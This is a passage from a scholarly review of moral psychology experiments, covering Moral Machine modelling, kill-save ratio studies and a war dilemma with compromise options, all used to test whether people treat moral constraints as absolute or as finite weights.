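| Kim and colleagues | Several choices from each of many people | No, all weights are finite |
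| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Simulated choices that affect family, group members and strangers | No, all weights are finite |
| Ayars and Nichols | Examples of violations, then judgments about a new rule | Not addressed; the experiments concern what a rule covers |
| Awad, Levine and colleagues | Judgments of acceptability and ratings of consequences | Yes, as a fixed preference in a given situation |
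| Maier and colleagues | Repeated choices with visible outcomes | No, following rules is a strategy that people can drop |
| Spiteri and colleagues | Simulations and differences between societies | No, all weights are finite |

None of them tests a strict rule against a finite weight on the same person's choices. Maier and colleagues compare ways of learning. Agrawal and colleagues added moral principles to a model of Moral Machine choices, but they gave each principle a finite weight.

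Bayesian methods could compare the two accounts with the same reasoning as in the Dalmatian example. Suppose a person refuses to kill one person to save 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 others. If she has an absolute constraint against killing and makes no mistakes, she is certain to refuse all five times. If she weighs the killing against the lives saved, she refuses all five times only if she treats the killing as worse than 100,000 deaths. Suppose the prior for the number of deaths she treats as equally bad runs from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. The chance that this number exceeds 100,000 is then one in six, so her refusals favour the constraint by 6 to 1.

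But if the prior ranges up to a trillion, the chance is seven in twelve, and the same refusals favour the constraint by less than 2 to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the largest weight the researcher's prior allows.

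## Finding rule-like patterns in millions of Moral Machine choices

Kim and colleagues chose their features before they looked at any choices, so their model could only weigh considerations they had already thought of. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for considerations that this approach would miss. They fitted a simple weighted model and a neural network to the same Moral Machine decisions, then studied the dilemmas where the two disagreed most. (A neural network is a flexible program that learns from examples which combinations of inputs predict an answer.) They used these disagreements to add terms to the weighted model until it predicted about as well as the network. One of the first terms they added looks like a moral rule that humans should be saved whenever they are on one side and animals are on the other.

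### Three weighted models and a neural network

The data were 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to kill one of two groups of pedestrians. In the "Utilitarian" model, the value of saving a side is

$$v_{\text{side}}=\sum_i u_i l_i$$

where $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side and $u_i$ is the weight of that type. The "Deontological" model ignores who the characters are:

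$$v_{\text{side}}=\sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

Here $f_m$ is 1 if principle $m$ applies to the side and 0 if not, and $\lambda_m$ is the principle's weight. The two principles are a penalty if the car must swerve to save the side and a penalty if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The "Hybrid" model adds the two sums. All three models use the logit choice rule.

The models' names describe them only loosely. The Utilitarian model can give a girl more weight than an old man, which someone who counts every life equally would not do. When Agrawal and colleagues gave all twenty characters the same weight in an earlier version of the analysis, the model predicted only 57% of decisions correctly.

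The network received the same information as the Hybrid model but had over 3,000 parameters instead of 22. The researchers trained every model on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.630 |
| Utilitarian | 0.719 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 |
| Hybrid with six added principles | 0.760 |
| Final weighted model | 0.768 |
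| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Empirical upper bound | 0.804 |

The upper bound comes from predicting the answer most people gave to each dilemma. People disagree about the same dilemma, so no model that makes the same prediction for everyone can do better. The true upper bound is probably below 0.804, because this method is tested on the same answers it was built from. For example, it is always right about a dilemma that only one visitor answered.

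The final model beats the Hybrid model by only 1.2 percentage points, or about one decision in 80. But this average includes some dilemmas in which the Hybrid predicts the wrong majority by a wide margin.

### Why the network is a better guide than the data

The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest errors, or *residuals*. With millions of dilemmas, many of the largest residuals come from noise. Let $f$ be the true pattern, $g$ the weighted model's prediction and $y=f+\epsilon$ an observed answer, where the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared gap between the model and the data is

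$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]+\sigma^2$$

If $\hat f$ is the network's prediction, the average squared gap between the model and the network is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-g)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(\hat f-f)]+\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f)^2]$$

In both equations, the first term on the right is the error that researchers want to find. More data make the network more accurate, which shrinks the last two terms of the second equation but leaves $\sigma^2$ unchanged. Once those two terms add up to less than $\sigma^2$, the network is the better guide to this error. Researchers cannot observe $f$, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had reached this point when the network began to predict better than the weighted models.

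A survey with more dilemmas also produces more extreme flukes. If opinion on every dilemma is evenly split and a hundred people answer each one, chance alone will put the most lopsided result about 17 percentage points from 50% in a survey of a thousand dilemmas and about 25 points in a survey of a million.

The largest gap between the Hybrid model's prediction and the data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, but could swerve into a dog and three cats instead. Of the 649 recorded answers, 99.4% were to kill the humans, whereas the Hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the 99.4% as noise.

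Ordinary sampling noise would never move 649 independent answers that far. This exact combination should have come up only a handful of times under the rules that Awad and colleagues published for generating dilemmas. Most likely, one person or program submitted the same answer repeatedly. The network was barely affected because it has to fit many similar dilemmas with the same parameters. A researcher who relied on raw residuals would have kept returning to this dilemma, because it topped the list in every later round.

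A network cannot filter out errors that affect a whole class of questions. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found such errors in a large set of choices between gambles. When one gamble was plainly better, people's choices in this dataset were consistently too close to an even split, probably because of extra noise in their decisions. If many Moral Machine visitors clicked carelessly, a network trained on their answers would learn the carelessness as part of the pattern.

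### The jaywalker and the cat

The gaps between the Hybrid model and the network were largest in dilemmas like those below, which Agrawal and colleagues listed in the earlier version. In each, the car is heading for a human who is crossing illegally. To spare the human, it must swerve into a pet that is crossing legally.

| Human and pet | People who spared the human | Weighted model | Neural network |
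|---|---|---|---|
| Baby in a stroller, cat | 82.6% | 42.5% | 80.1% |
| Pregnant woman, cat | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Man, cat | 69.2% | 30.8% | 73.4% |
| Male doctor, dog | 68.8% | 30.7% | 70.7% |
| Old woman, cat | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |

The weighted model predicts that most people will save the pet, because the penalties for jaywalking and swerving together outweigh the difference in value between a human and a pet. Raising the weights for humans would fix these five predictions, but the same weights apply when there are humans on both sides, so one extra person would then count for too much. Lowering the penalties for jaywalking would make the predictions worse for dilemmas between two humans.

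Agrawal and colleagues added a yes-or-no term that favours the human side whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. They then added a similar term for old against young, followed by four more for sex, fitness, social status and group size. In later rounds they let these terms vary with the traffic signal and the car's direction.

The weights they published for the final model show how the repair works for the man and the cat.

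| Consideration | Effect on the man's advantage |
|---|---|
| A man rather than a cat | +0.05 |
| He is crossing illegally and the cat legally | −1.12 |
| The car must swerve to spare him | −0.43 |
| Humans-versus-animals terms | +2.36 |
| Total | +0.88 |

Without the humans-versus-animals terms, the total would be −1.49, and the logit rule would give the man an 18% chance of being spared. With them, his predicted chance is 71%, close to the observed 69%.

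In the final model, a man's own weight is 0.339 and a dog's is 0.333, so nearly all of the preference for humans over dogs comes from the added terms. Agrawal and colleagues also built a model without those terms, in which a man's weight is 0.692 and a dog's is 0.152. The weights depend on what else is in the model, so they don't measure how much people value a man or a dog.

A routine search would miss the new term because whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on every character on both sides, and no combination of three features can express that. The alternative model is an example of such a search. It began with all the features of the Hybrid model and every combination of two or three of them, 1,562 terms in all, and a statistical procedure cut these to 181. Its accuracy was 0.758, slightly below that of the Hybrid model, which added only six principles.

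Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) found a similar pattern in a more recent network. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on Moral Machine data and reached 77% accuracy. Its preference for humans over animals arose mainly in the second of its two layers, which they took to mean that the preference depends on several characters together. Its treatment of criminals arose almost entirely in the first layer.

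### Three follow-up experiments

Patterns found by searching through data may be due to chance, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of theirs on new people. They recruited 2,086 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and registered their predictions in advance.

The first experiment tested an exception to the humans-versus-animals principle. The improved model had predicted too much support for criminals in dilemmas against animals, so the researchers had added a separate term for them. In the experiment, participants chose between sparing a dog and sparing a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the signal and the car's direction, 63% to 78% spared the criminal, and 79% to 91% spared the other humans. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant, with gaps of 9 to 24 percentage points.

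Agrawal and colleagues call this dehumanisation, meaning that participants denied criminals a protection that other humans receive. They argue that a wish to punish criminals, or a belief that society is better off without them, would already be included in the criminal's own weight. That argument works only if such motives count equally in every dilemma. Someone who thinks a criminal deserves less help might apply that view more strongly when an innocent dog would die in his place. In every version of the experiment, most participants still saved the criminal.

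The second experiment concerned children who jaywalk. When Moral Machine visitors had to choose between an old woman in the car's path and a girl who was jaywalking, 72% spared the girl. Only 61% did so when an adult woman accompanied each of them. An additive model predicts no change, because adding the same woman to both sides cancels out her weight. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for crossing illegally but not an adult.

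In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference were not. However, the percentages in the results table run in the opposite direction from the prediction, with 73% sparing the girl alone and 81% sparing her side when the adults were added. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect reversed. The significance test cannot show which, because it detects differences in either direction. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak support for the theory about children.

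The third experiment tested how people treat pedestrians when there is no traffic signal. When the car was heading for a woman rather than a man, or for an athlete rather than a large person, participants spared the woman or the athlete at a rate roughly halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the man or the large person, they spared that person less often than the halfway rate. For example, 14% spared an adult man, compared with a halfway rate of 25%. All eight results matched the predictions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt only to the people they already wanted to save.

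Ordinary weighing could produce much of this pattern, because the logit curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A total of −1.8 gives the man a 14% chance of being spared. If crossing legally adds 1.7 and crossing illegally subtracts 1.7, his chances become 48% and 3%, which average 25%. Without a signal, 55% spared the woman. The same weight gives her an average of 53%, close to the observed 50%. This explanation works only if the signal matters more in these dilemmas than usual, since its general weight in the final model is only 1.1. Still, a gap from the halfway point is not by itself evidence of biased reasoning about blame.

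### A principle with a finite weight

Agrawal and colleagues describe the added terms as deontological principles, but most have little to do with constraints as philosophers understand them. A preference for saving athletes over large people, for example, doesn't morally limit what one may do to anyone. The humans-versus-animals term is the best candidate for a rule, but its weight is finite, so large enough numbers can outweigh it, just as they can outweigh the fixed penalties that act as difference thresholds. If the other terms stay the same, each extra dog adds 0.333 to the value of saving the dogs, so the final model predicts a slight preference for saving four dogs crossing legally over one man crossing illegally.

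Hardly any of the data could be used to test that prediction. The Moral Machine's dilemmas about species always set humans against an equal number of pets. Only the one fully random dilemma in each session could set a lone human against a group of pets, and it rarely did.

The data do contain some evidence about strict priority. If everyone put humans first and made mistakes at a constant rate, the traffic signal would make no difference when a man faced a dog. But when the car was heading for the man, 81% spared him if he was crossing legally and 66% if he was crossing illegally. In the final model, the signal matters about a third as much in humans-versus-animals dilemmas as its general weight would imply. This reduced influence is consistent with a priority for humans, but not with a strict priority that everyone follows.

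The results for criminals set a tighter limit. Anyone who puts every human before every pet must spare a criminal over a pet, even when the criminal is crossing illegally. In the least favourable version of this dilemma, 37% of Moral Machine visitors and 63% of the participants in the experiment spared the criminal. Leaving mistakes aside, these are the largest shares of each group that could follow a humans-first rule without exceptions. More people could follow a narrower rule that excludes criminals or jaywalkers.

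### Explanations that need no moral rule

Attention is an alternative explanation. Agrawal and colleagues themselves connect the added terms to research on similarity, in which people focus on the features that distinguish two options. Since nearly every Moral Machine dilemma was built around a single contrast, visitors who noticed it may have paid less attention to the signal. To test this, researchers could put a dog beside the jaywalking man and leave the cat on the other side. Someone who puts human lives first should still spare the man. If attention is the explanation, the signal should regain some of its influence because the contrast between humans and animals is less clear.

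The pattern could also arise because the first person saved counts for more than each additional one. Suppose the first human on a side is worth 2 and each further human 0.4. If a model uses one fixed weight per human, that weight will fall between these values, so the model will undervalue a lone human facing a lone pet. The five failures above were all one against one, as we would expect under this explanation, but small groups are also the ones that recur often enough for researchers to list. If diminishing value is the cause, the failures should fade as both groups grow to five, whereas a humans-first rule applies at any size.

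Third, the pattern could come from pooling the choices of people with different values. Suppose 80% of visitors value a human 10 points more than a pet, the other 20% value a pet 10 points more than a human, and everyone adds 2 points for crossing legally. Each person adds up these fixed weights without error. When the choice is between a man and a cat, 80% save the man, whether or not he is jaywalking. When the choice is between a jaywalking man and a woman crossing legally, and people value the two equally, everyone saves the woman.

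A single set of weights fitted to all of them needs a human advantage of 1.4 to reproduce the 80%, and a signal weight of at least 4.6 for 99% or more to save the woman. These weights predict that only 4% will save the jaywalking man over the cat, but 80% do. Adding a term for humans-versus-animals dilemmas would correct the pooled model's error, even though nobody in this population treats those dilemmas as special.

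Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows that the same kind of illusion occurs in real data. In a snack experiment, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks. If everyone shared one scale of value, at least 84% should have favoured KitKat over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% did. People with fixed but different tastes can produce these numbers, for instance if many of those who like chocolate prefer KitKat and others always choose Fruit Snacks. In this dataset and another on judgments of images, Si found that differences between people were enough to explain the anomalies.

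To rule out this explanation for the Moral Machine, researchers would have to follow individuals across matched dilemmas. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* comes closer to this by counting how often each of 51,122 people who answered all thirteen dilemmas followed or disregarded various principles. But each session included only two dilemmas about species, so these counts can't show whether any one person was following a rule or applying a large weight.

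Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumed a weighted model from the start and that this form may be wrong. They added terms to the model but never tried replacing it with a strict ordering. Their model matched the network's accuracy, but that doesn't show the weighted form is right, because a weighted model with enough terms can imitate many rules. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) makes the related point that people can easily understand a model that doesn't match how they decide.

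The same method can start from a rule instead. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied it to an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. Their reference network was Centaur, a language model trained on the choices of 60,000 people in psychology experiments. The first candidate model was a strict rule that chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted several choices that this rule got wrong, in which people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert had approved it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the model's error score from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) later had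 a language model propose the revisions, and many of the resulting models also combined a strict ordering with weighing.

Those researchers fitted models to each participant's choices separately, using 96 choices per person in the automated study, so they could compare how well a rule and a set of weights explained the same person's choices. A comparable moral experiment would need dozens of dilemmas per person, including some that require choosing between one human and many pets.

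## Experiments that vary how many lives are saved

The largest trade in the Moral Machine is five lives for one. Someone who refuses it may have an absolute constraint or a high threshold, and someone who accepts it may count only deaths or have a low threshold. Varying the ratio of lives saved to lives taken helps distinguish these possibilities. Someone who counts only deaths should accept killing 99 people to save 100, while someone with an absolute constraint should refuse to kill one person to save any number. Anyone who refuses at a low ratio and accepts at a higher one fits neither description. Their answers could still reflect either a ratio threshold or a weight, because both lead to the same choices.

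### Earlier experiments with larger numbers

Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, asked 71 students what they would do in 14 dilemmas. In the standard versions, one death would save about five people, and in the "catastrophe" versions about nineteen. On a scale from 0 (firmly refusing the sacrifice) to 1 (firmly accepting it), the average answer rose from 0.45 to 0.54. In the footbridge dilemma it rose from 0.10 to 0.27, so most students still would not push.

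In eight of the dilemmas, the victim would certainly or very probably have died anyway. In one, soldiers will kill everyone hiding in a cellar, including a crying baby, unless someone smothers the baby. Approving of that is different from approving of killing someone who would otherwise live. But in the other six dilemmas, where the victim was safe unless someone acted, the average rose by a similar amount, from 0.45 to 0.53.

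Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, put far more lives at stake. In their version of the footbridge case, as Bartels describes it, billions of people will die from a virus unless someone pushes the man. Most participants (68%) said that pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24% said it would be wrong, all things considered. So at least 44% thought that the push broke a rule but was not wrong overall. We would expect this from people who think a constraint still applies even when something outweighs it.

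In two other experiments, reported in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) used ratios as high as 500 lives saved for one person killed. They found that at such ratios people could approve a killing without much mental effort, even under time pressure. In some of their scenarios, however, the victim would have died with everyone else if nobody acted.

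Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms to Integrate Representations of Probability*, varied the number of people in danger and the chance that they would escape without help. According to the Harvard Gazette (2010), many of the brain regions active in these decisions play a similar role in choices about money and food. But participants were choosing which of two groups to rescue, and neither option required killing anyone, so someone with an absolute constraint against killing could still weigh lives freely.

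### Killing one to save two or a hundred

In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted to study dilemmas in which the victim would otherwise live and the number of people saved is well short of a catastrophe. In their first study, a man named Harry has a plan to save people from a terrorist attack that requires the death of a bystander. Participants rated whether Harry should carry out the plan, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). The researchers recruited 122 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 110 who passed an attention check. Each person rated one version of the plan.

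| Harry's plan | Mean rating | Share of ratings above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 2.04 | 81% |

Nobody rated more than one version, but if the groups were alike, at least 32% of people would reject killing one to save two and accept killing one to save a hundred. That figure is the gap between 48% and 80%. Such people would neither follow an absolute rule against killing nor simply count deaths. The estimate is rough because each group had fewer than 31 people, and the true gap could be as small as 8 points.

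Rejecting the plan to kill 99 people to save 100 is weaker evidence against the idea that people only count deaths. Suppose someone who only counts deaths suspects that the plan has a 2% chance of failing. She would expect it to save 98 people on average, fewer than the 99 it kills, so she should reject it. Ryazanov and colleagues cite evidence that when a story presents an outcome as certain, people often assume it is less likely. To reject the one-for-two plan for this reason, she would have to think it more likely to fail than to succeed.

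### Ratio or difference

Participants rated killing one to save two very differently from killing 99 to save 100, although both save one life on balance. This suggests that the ratio of lives saved to lives lost matters more than the difference between them. To test this, the researchers kept the ratio at two and raised the difference from 1 to 10 to 100. They presented Harry's plan to 135 participants and a more detailed story to 129 others.

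In the detailed story, someone has accidentally fired a missile at an inhabited house. Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field below.

| Numbers killed and saved | Mean for Harry's plan | Mean for Bob's rocket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.16 | 2.00 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.27 | 1.85 |

Neither set of differences was statistically significant. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that such null results are weak evidence on their own, because the studies were large enough to detect only fairly big effects. For Harry's plan, 49% of participants were in favour at the smallest numbers and 59% at the largest. Given the sample size, up to three in ten people could have had difference thresholds that the largest trade exceeded but the smallest did not. The missile study makes this less likely, since 80% of participants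 already favoured killing one to save two, and the share did not rise with the numbers.

Bob's rocket received much higher ratings than Harry's plan. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that people are more willing to act when a story has concrete details. However, the stories also differ in that Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, while the deaths in the field are a side effect of Bob's plan. Nelkin and colleagues find it odd that participants favoured Bob's killing four people to save five but were neutral about Harry's killing one to save two.

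A threshold on the ratio in one story therefore may not apply in another.

### Risky killings and uncertain rescues

To include risk, Ryazanov and colleagues define the *expected ratio* by multiplying each number of people by the probability that they will be saved or killed:

$$\text{expected ratio}=\frac{N_{\text{saved}}\times P_{\text{saved}}}{N_{\text{killed}}\times P_{\text{killed}}}$$

A 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five has an expected ratio of 5, the same as certainly killing one person to save five. Two larger studies used the missile story with expected ratios of 1.25, 2 and 5. In one, with 616 participants, the rocket might not kill the people in the field. In the other, with 603 participants, the rocket was certain to kill them, but the missile might have missed its target anyway. When the researchers lowered the probability, they raised the number of people at risk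 to keep the expected ratio the same.

| Probability | Mean when the killing was uncertain | Mean when the danger to the others was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.18 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.62 |

For uncertain killings, the expected ratio predicted the ratings well. The mean rating rose from 1.41 at a ratio of 1.25 to 1.86 at 2 and 2.97 at 5, and the probability of killing made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that many people have an absolute constraint with a limit on risk. Someone with a 5% limit might accept a 1% chance of killing but would reject all the higher chances tested. The share in favour fell only from 83% at a 1% risk to between 74% and 80% at the higher risks, so only a small group could have such a limit.

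For uncertain rescues, the expected ratio still had some effect, but the probability mattered more. When the missile was certain to hit five people, 93% favoured killing one person to stop it. When it had a 1% chance of hitting 500, only 44% did. In the second case, there was a 99% chance that killing the one person would save nobody.

Support fell from 84% to 40%, averaged over the three ratios. If people multiplied lives by probabilities, then at least 44% of them gave answers that no constant weight on killing can explain.

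One possible explanation is that each additional life saved counts for less. If the value of saving $S$ people is the square root of $S$, a 1% chance of saving 500 is worth only a tenth as much as saving five for certain. But if each killing counts in full, killing 100 to save 200 should look far worse than killing one to save two, and participants rated these about equally. If each additional killing also counts for less, those equal ratings make sense, but a 1% chance of killing 100 people should seem much better than certainly killing one, and participants showed no such preference. A weighted model that fits all three results needs something more, such as a special value on rescues that are certain to be needed.

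Nelkin and colleagues describe related experiments in which the certainty of killing also mattered. Participants thought Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 25% to save two people, but not from 75% to 100%, although both acts add one expected death. Other participants, who had to choose between raising the risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, showed no significant preference, although the first adds 19 times as many expected deaths. An expected-value calculation with any constant weight on killing would favour the second.

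The way researchers ask about risk can also change the result. When participants rated one plan at a time, they gave nearly the same ratings to certainly killing one bystander and to a 25% chance of killing four. When they had to choose between the two plans, they preferred to spread the risk. Nelkin and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person can think that Bob should fire either rocket rather than do nothing and still think one rocket is better.

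### How sharp thresholds produce a smooth average

The means in these studies rise gradually, but sharp individual thresholds could produce that pattern, as with swerving in the Moral Machine. An invented example with ten respondents to questions like those about Harry shows how. Three accept any plan that saves more people than it kills. Two need at least two lives saved for each person killed, one needs five, one needs twenty and one needs a hundred. The last two refuse at any number. All ten are sure of their answers, so they always answer −4 or 4.

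| Lives saved per person killed | How many of the ten accept | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 2.4 |

Average confidence rises much as it did in the first study, although no one's confidence rises gradually. The average reaches zero at a ratio of two, but only two of the ten people have a threshold there. At a million lives the average is clearly positive, although two people still refuse.

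Ten people who all became more confident at the same gradual rate would produce the same means. The spread of the ratings can rule out only the extreme cases. The standard deviation would be 0 if everyone responded identically, and about 4 at a ratio of two for the ten people described earlier. For Harry's one-for-two plan, the observed standard deviation was 2.45, so people disagreed with one another, but many of them were less than certain.

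Confidence also differs from permissibility. Ryazanov and colleagues asked about confidence because many philosophers think wrongness doesn't come in degrees. But a rating of 0 could come from someone who is unsure, or from someone who is sure that Harry may carry out the plan but need not. The researchers counted both as saying he should not act. And if a person's rating rises from 1 to 3 as more lives are at stake, she has only become more confident in the same verdict.

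In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, Engelmann and Waldmann asked participants whether an action was morally justified, which is closer to asking whether it was permissible. When the harm was a side effect, these judgments also depended on the ratio of those helped to those harmed.

### Is this threshold deontology?

Ryazanov and colleagues argue that threshold deontology is the only theory that fits the full set of judgments. They allow that people have different thresholds and acknowledge that the data cannot establish that such a principle causes the judgments. Another reason for caution, given in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, is that ordinary people's moral judgments are unlikely to be fully consistent from one context to another.

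The case is strongest for Harry's plan, where a good number of people must be changing their answer as the ratio rises. It is weaker for the missile story, where 64% of participants in one study and 72% in the other favoured firing when Bob was certain to kill four people and save five. Most people's answers to that story are therefore compatible with simply counting deaths.

Ryazanov and colleagues also consider Cohen and Ahn's rival theory that people choose whatever has the most personal value for them. They think threshold deontology better explains why people treat doing harm differently from allowing it. But personal value can include a strong aversion to doing harm, and a weighted model that includes this aversion predicts the same switch when the ratio of lives saved to lives lost is high enough.

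Nelkin and colleagues argue that *rights consequentialism*, the view that deaths by killing are worse than other deaths, cannot explain their results. If Harry does nothing, terrorists will kill two people in one case and a hundred in the other. However bad a killing is, one killing is less bad than two, so a rights consequentialist should approve the plan in both cases. Participants were evenly split on the plan in the first case and mostly in favour of it in the second.

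This is a good argument against anyone who wants as few killings as possible, whoever commits them. It does not apply to the missile studies, because people who die from an accidental launch have not been murdered. Someone who thinks one killing is as bad as three accidental deaths would refuse to kill one person to save two but would agree to kill one to save five.

The argument also doesn't rule out an agent-relative weight, which makes Harry's own killings count for more in his decision than killings by terrorists. If they count ten times as much, the weight works like a ratio threshold of ten, so Harry should not kill one person to save two but should kill one to save a hundred. With this weight, killing 100 to save 200 is as unacceptable as killing one to save two, which matches the results on ratio and difference. The argument does show that many participants cared about who does the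 killing, but not whether they treated that as a constraint with a threshold or as a large weight.

### People who refuse at every ratio

For Harry's plan, 20% of participants, only six people, did not favour killing one person to save a hundred, and some of them may have been undecided. With the missile, 14% in one study and 7% in the other did not favour killing one to save five. These people's thresholds could lie just above the ratio they saw, since they weren't asked about a higher one.

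The 24% who thought it wrong to push a man even to save billions are more likely to hold an absolute constraint. If everyone who refused when a hundred lives were at stake had a threshold only somewhat above a hundred, almost nobody should refuse when billions are at stake. However, the two figures come from different stories, and some participants may have doubted that pushing a man off a bridge could stop a virus.

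Bartels asked students whether they agreed with moral principles, including the statement that potential harm to others is always wrong, whatever the benefits. Those who agreed more with such principles were less willing to make sacrifices in the standard dilemmas (a correlation of −0.26). In the catastrophe versions, the correlation was −0.19 and no longer statistically significant. If agreement reflected absolute constraints, it should matter at least as much when more lives were at stake, because other people would become more willing to make sacrifices while absolutists would not. But the catastrophe versions involved only nineteen lives, and a sample of 71 students is too small to distinguish between the two correlations.

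Following the same person from low ratios to high ones would be more informative, but Bartels never showed a student two versions of the same dilemma. He found that 48 of the 71 students were more willing on average to make the sacrifice in the catastrophe versions they saw. The other 23 were not, which could be due to firm refusal, firm acceptance or chance.

*Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, a brain-imaging study with models fitted to individuals, reports that every participant generally preferred to save more lives, although their choices also depended strongly on how deserving they thought the people were. Someone with this general preference could still refuse certain trades.

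In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) had participants repeatedly decide, with real incentives, how to divide harm between one person and a group of three. They distinguish two kinds of deontological preference, Rawlsian and Kantian, and contrast both with a utilitarian preference for the greatest total welfare. Repeated choices can show whether a person is consistent. Increasing the group from three to thirty or three hundred would show whether someone who always protects the individual over a group of three eventually switches to protecting the group.

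## Experiments that offer a compromise

In the ratio experiments, participants could only approve or reject a killing, which makes it hard to test an influential theory about why people refuse. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explains reactions to the footbridge case with a *dual-process theory*. The thought of shoving someone to his death sets off an emotional alarm against doing harm, while separate reasoning about costs and benefits leads people towards saving the five. In *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure* (2012), Fiery Cushman and Greene argued that this conflict is why such dilemmas are hard to resolve. Cushman and Greene described the outputs of the two processes as "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences", in a passage that Guzmán and colleagues quote.

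This claim of non-negotiability resembles an absolute constraint, except that reasoning sometimes overrides it. A person may push on one occasion and refuse on another, but she never balances the two demands. A dilemma with only two options, such as the footbridge, cannot test that prediction, because someone who would like to balance the demands has to choose one of the same two extremes as someone who can't. Cushman and Greene called their hypothesis speculative and asked for an empirical test.

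### The war dilemma

Guzmán and colleagues designed a dilemma with options in between. Country A is certain to win a war against country B and must decide how to end it. It can fight B's army, bomb B's civilians or do some of both. The more civilians it kills, the sooner B surrenders and the fewer soldiers die. In one scenario, Guzmán and colleagues offered these outcomes and asked which one "feels morally right":

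| Civilians killed (millions) | Soldiers who die (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 |

The participants were 1,745 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk in 2016. Each responded to 21 scenarios, in which the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7. Killing all the civilians always led to the fewest deaths. Six of the scenarios offered only the two extremes, for comparison with ordinary dilemmas.

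Everyone answered the 21 scenarios twice, with a different background story each time. In the baseline story, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers against their will. In the other story, either the civilians supported the war (845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (900 participants).

Altogether, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. A few may have done so by mistake, but 85% of those who compromised in a given story did so at least three times, and they averaged 8.8 compromises in 15 opportunities. Another 367 people, or 21%, gave the same extreme answer all 42 times, either killing no civilians or killing all of them. The remaining 8% never compromised but switched between the two extremes.

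Most participants compromised, which meant accepting the killing of at least a million civilians, so they had no absolute constraint against bombing civilians. They also didn't use constant weights or a simple threshold on the ratio, since either would have led them to one extreme or the other.

It is less clear that the result carries over to the footbridge, where a person can choose not to kill anyone. Every option in the war dilemma involves killing. Even if country A does not bomb, six million conscripts die, about half of them on the enemy side. No option can satisfy an alarm that commands "do not harm." Berman and Kupor (2020) found that when some harm is unavoidable, people can come to want trade-offs they would otherwise refuse. The war dilemma may therefore make people more willing to accept trade-offs than a case in which they could avoid killing.

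### The fitted weights

On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. They also protected people who had not chosen the war. Guzmán and colleagues summarised the average answers with the formula

$$v=\alpha^{1/\sigma}c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $c$ is the number of civilians spared, $s$ is the number of soldiers saved, and $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. The other parameter, $\sigma$, measures how strongly choices respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian. It came out close to 2 in all three stories, which simplifies the formula to roughly

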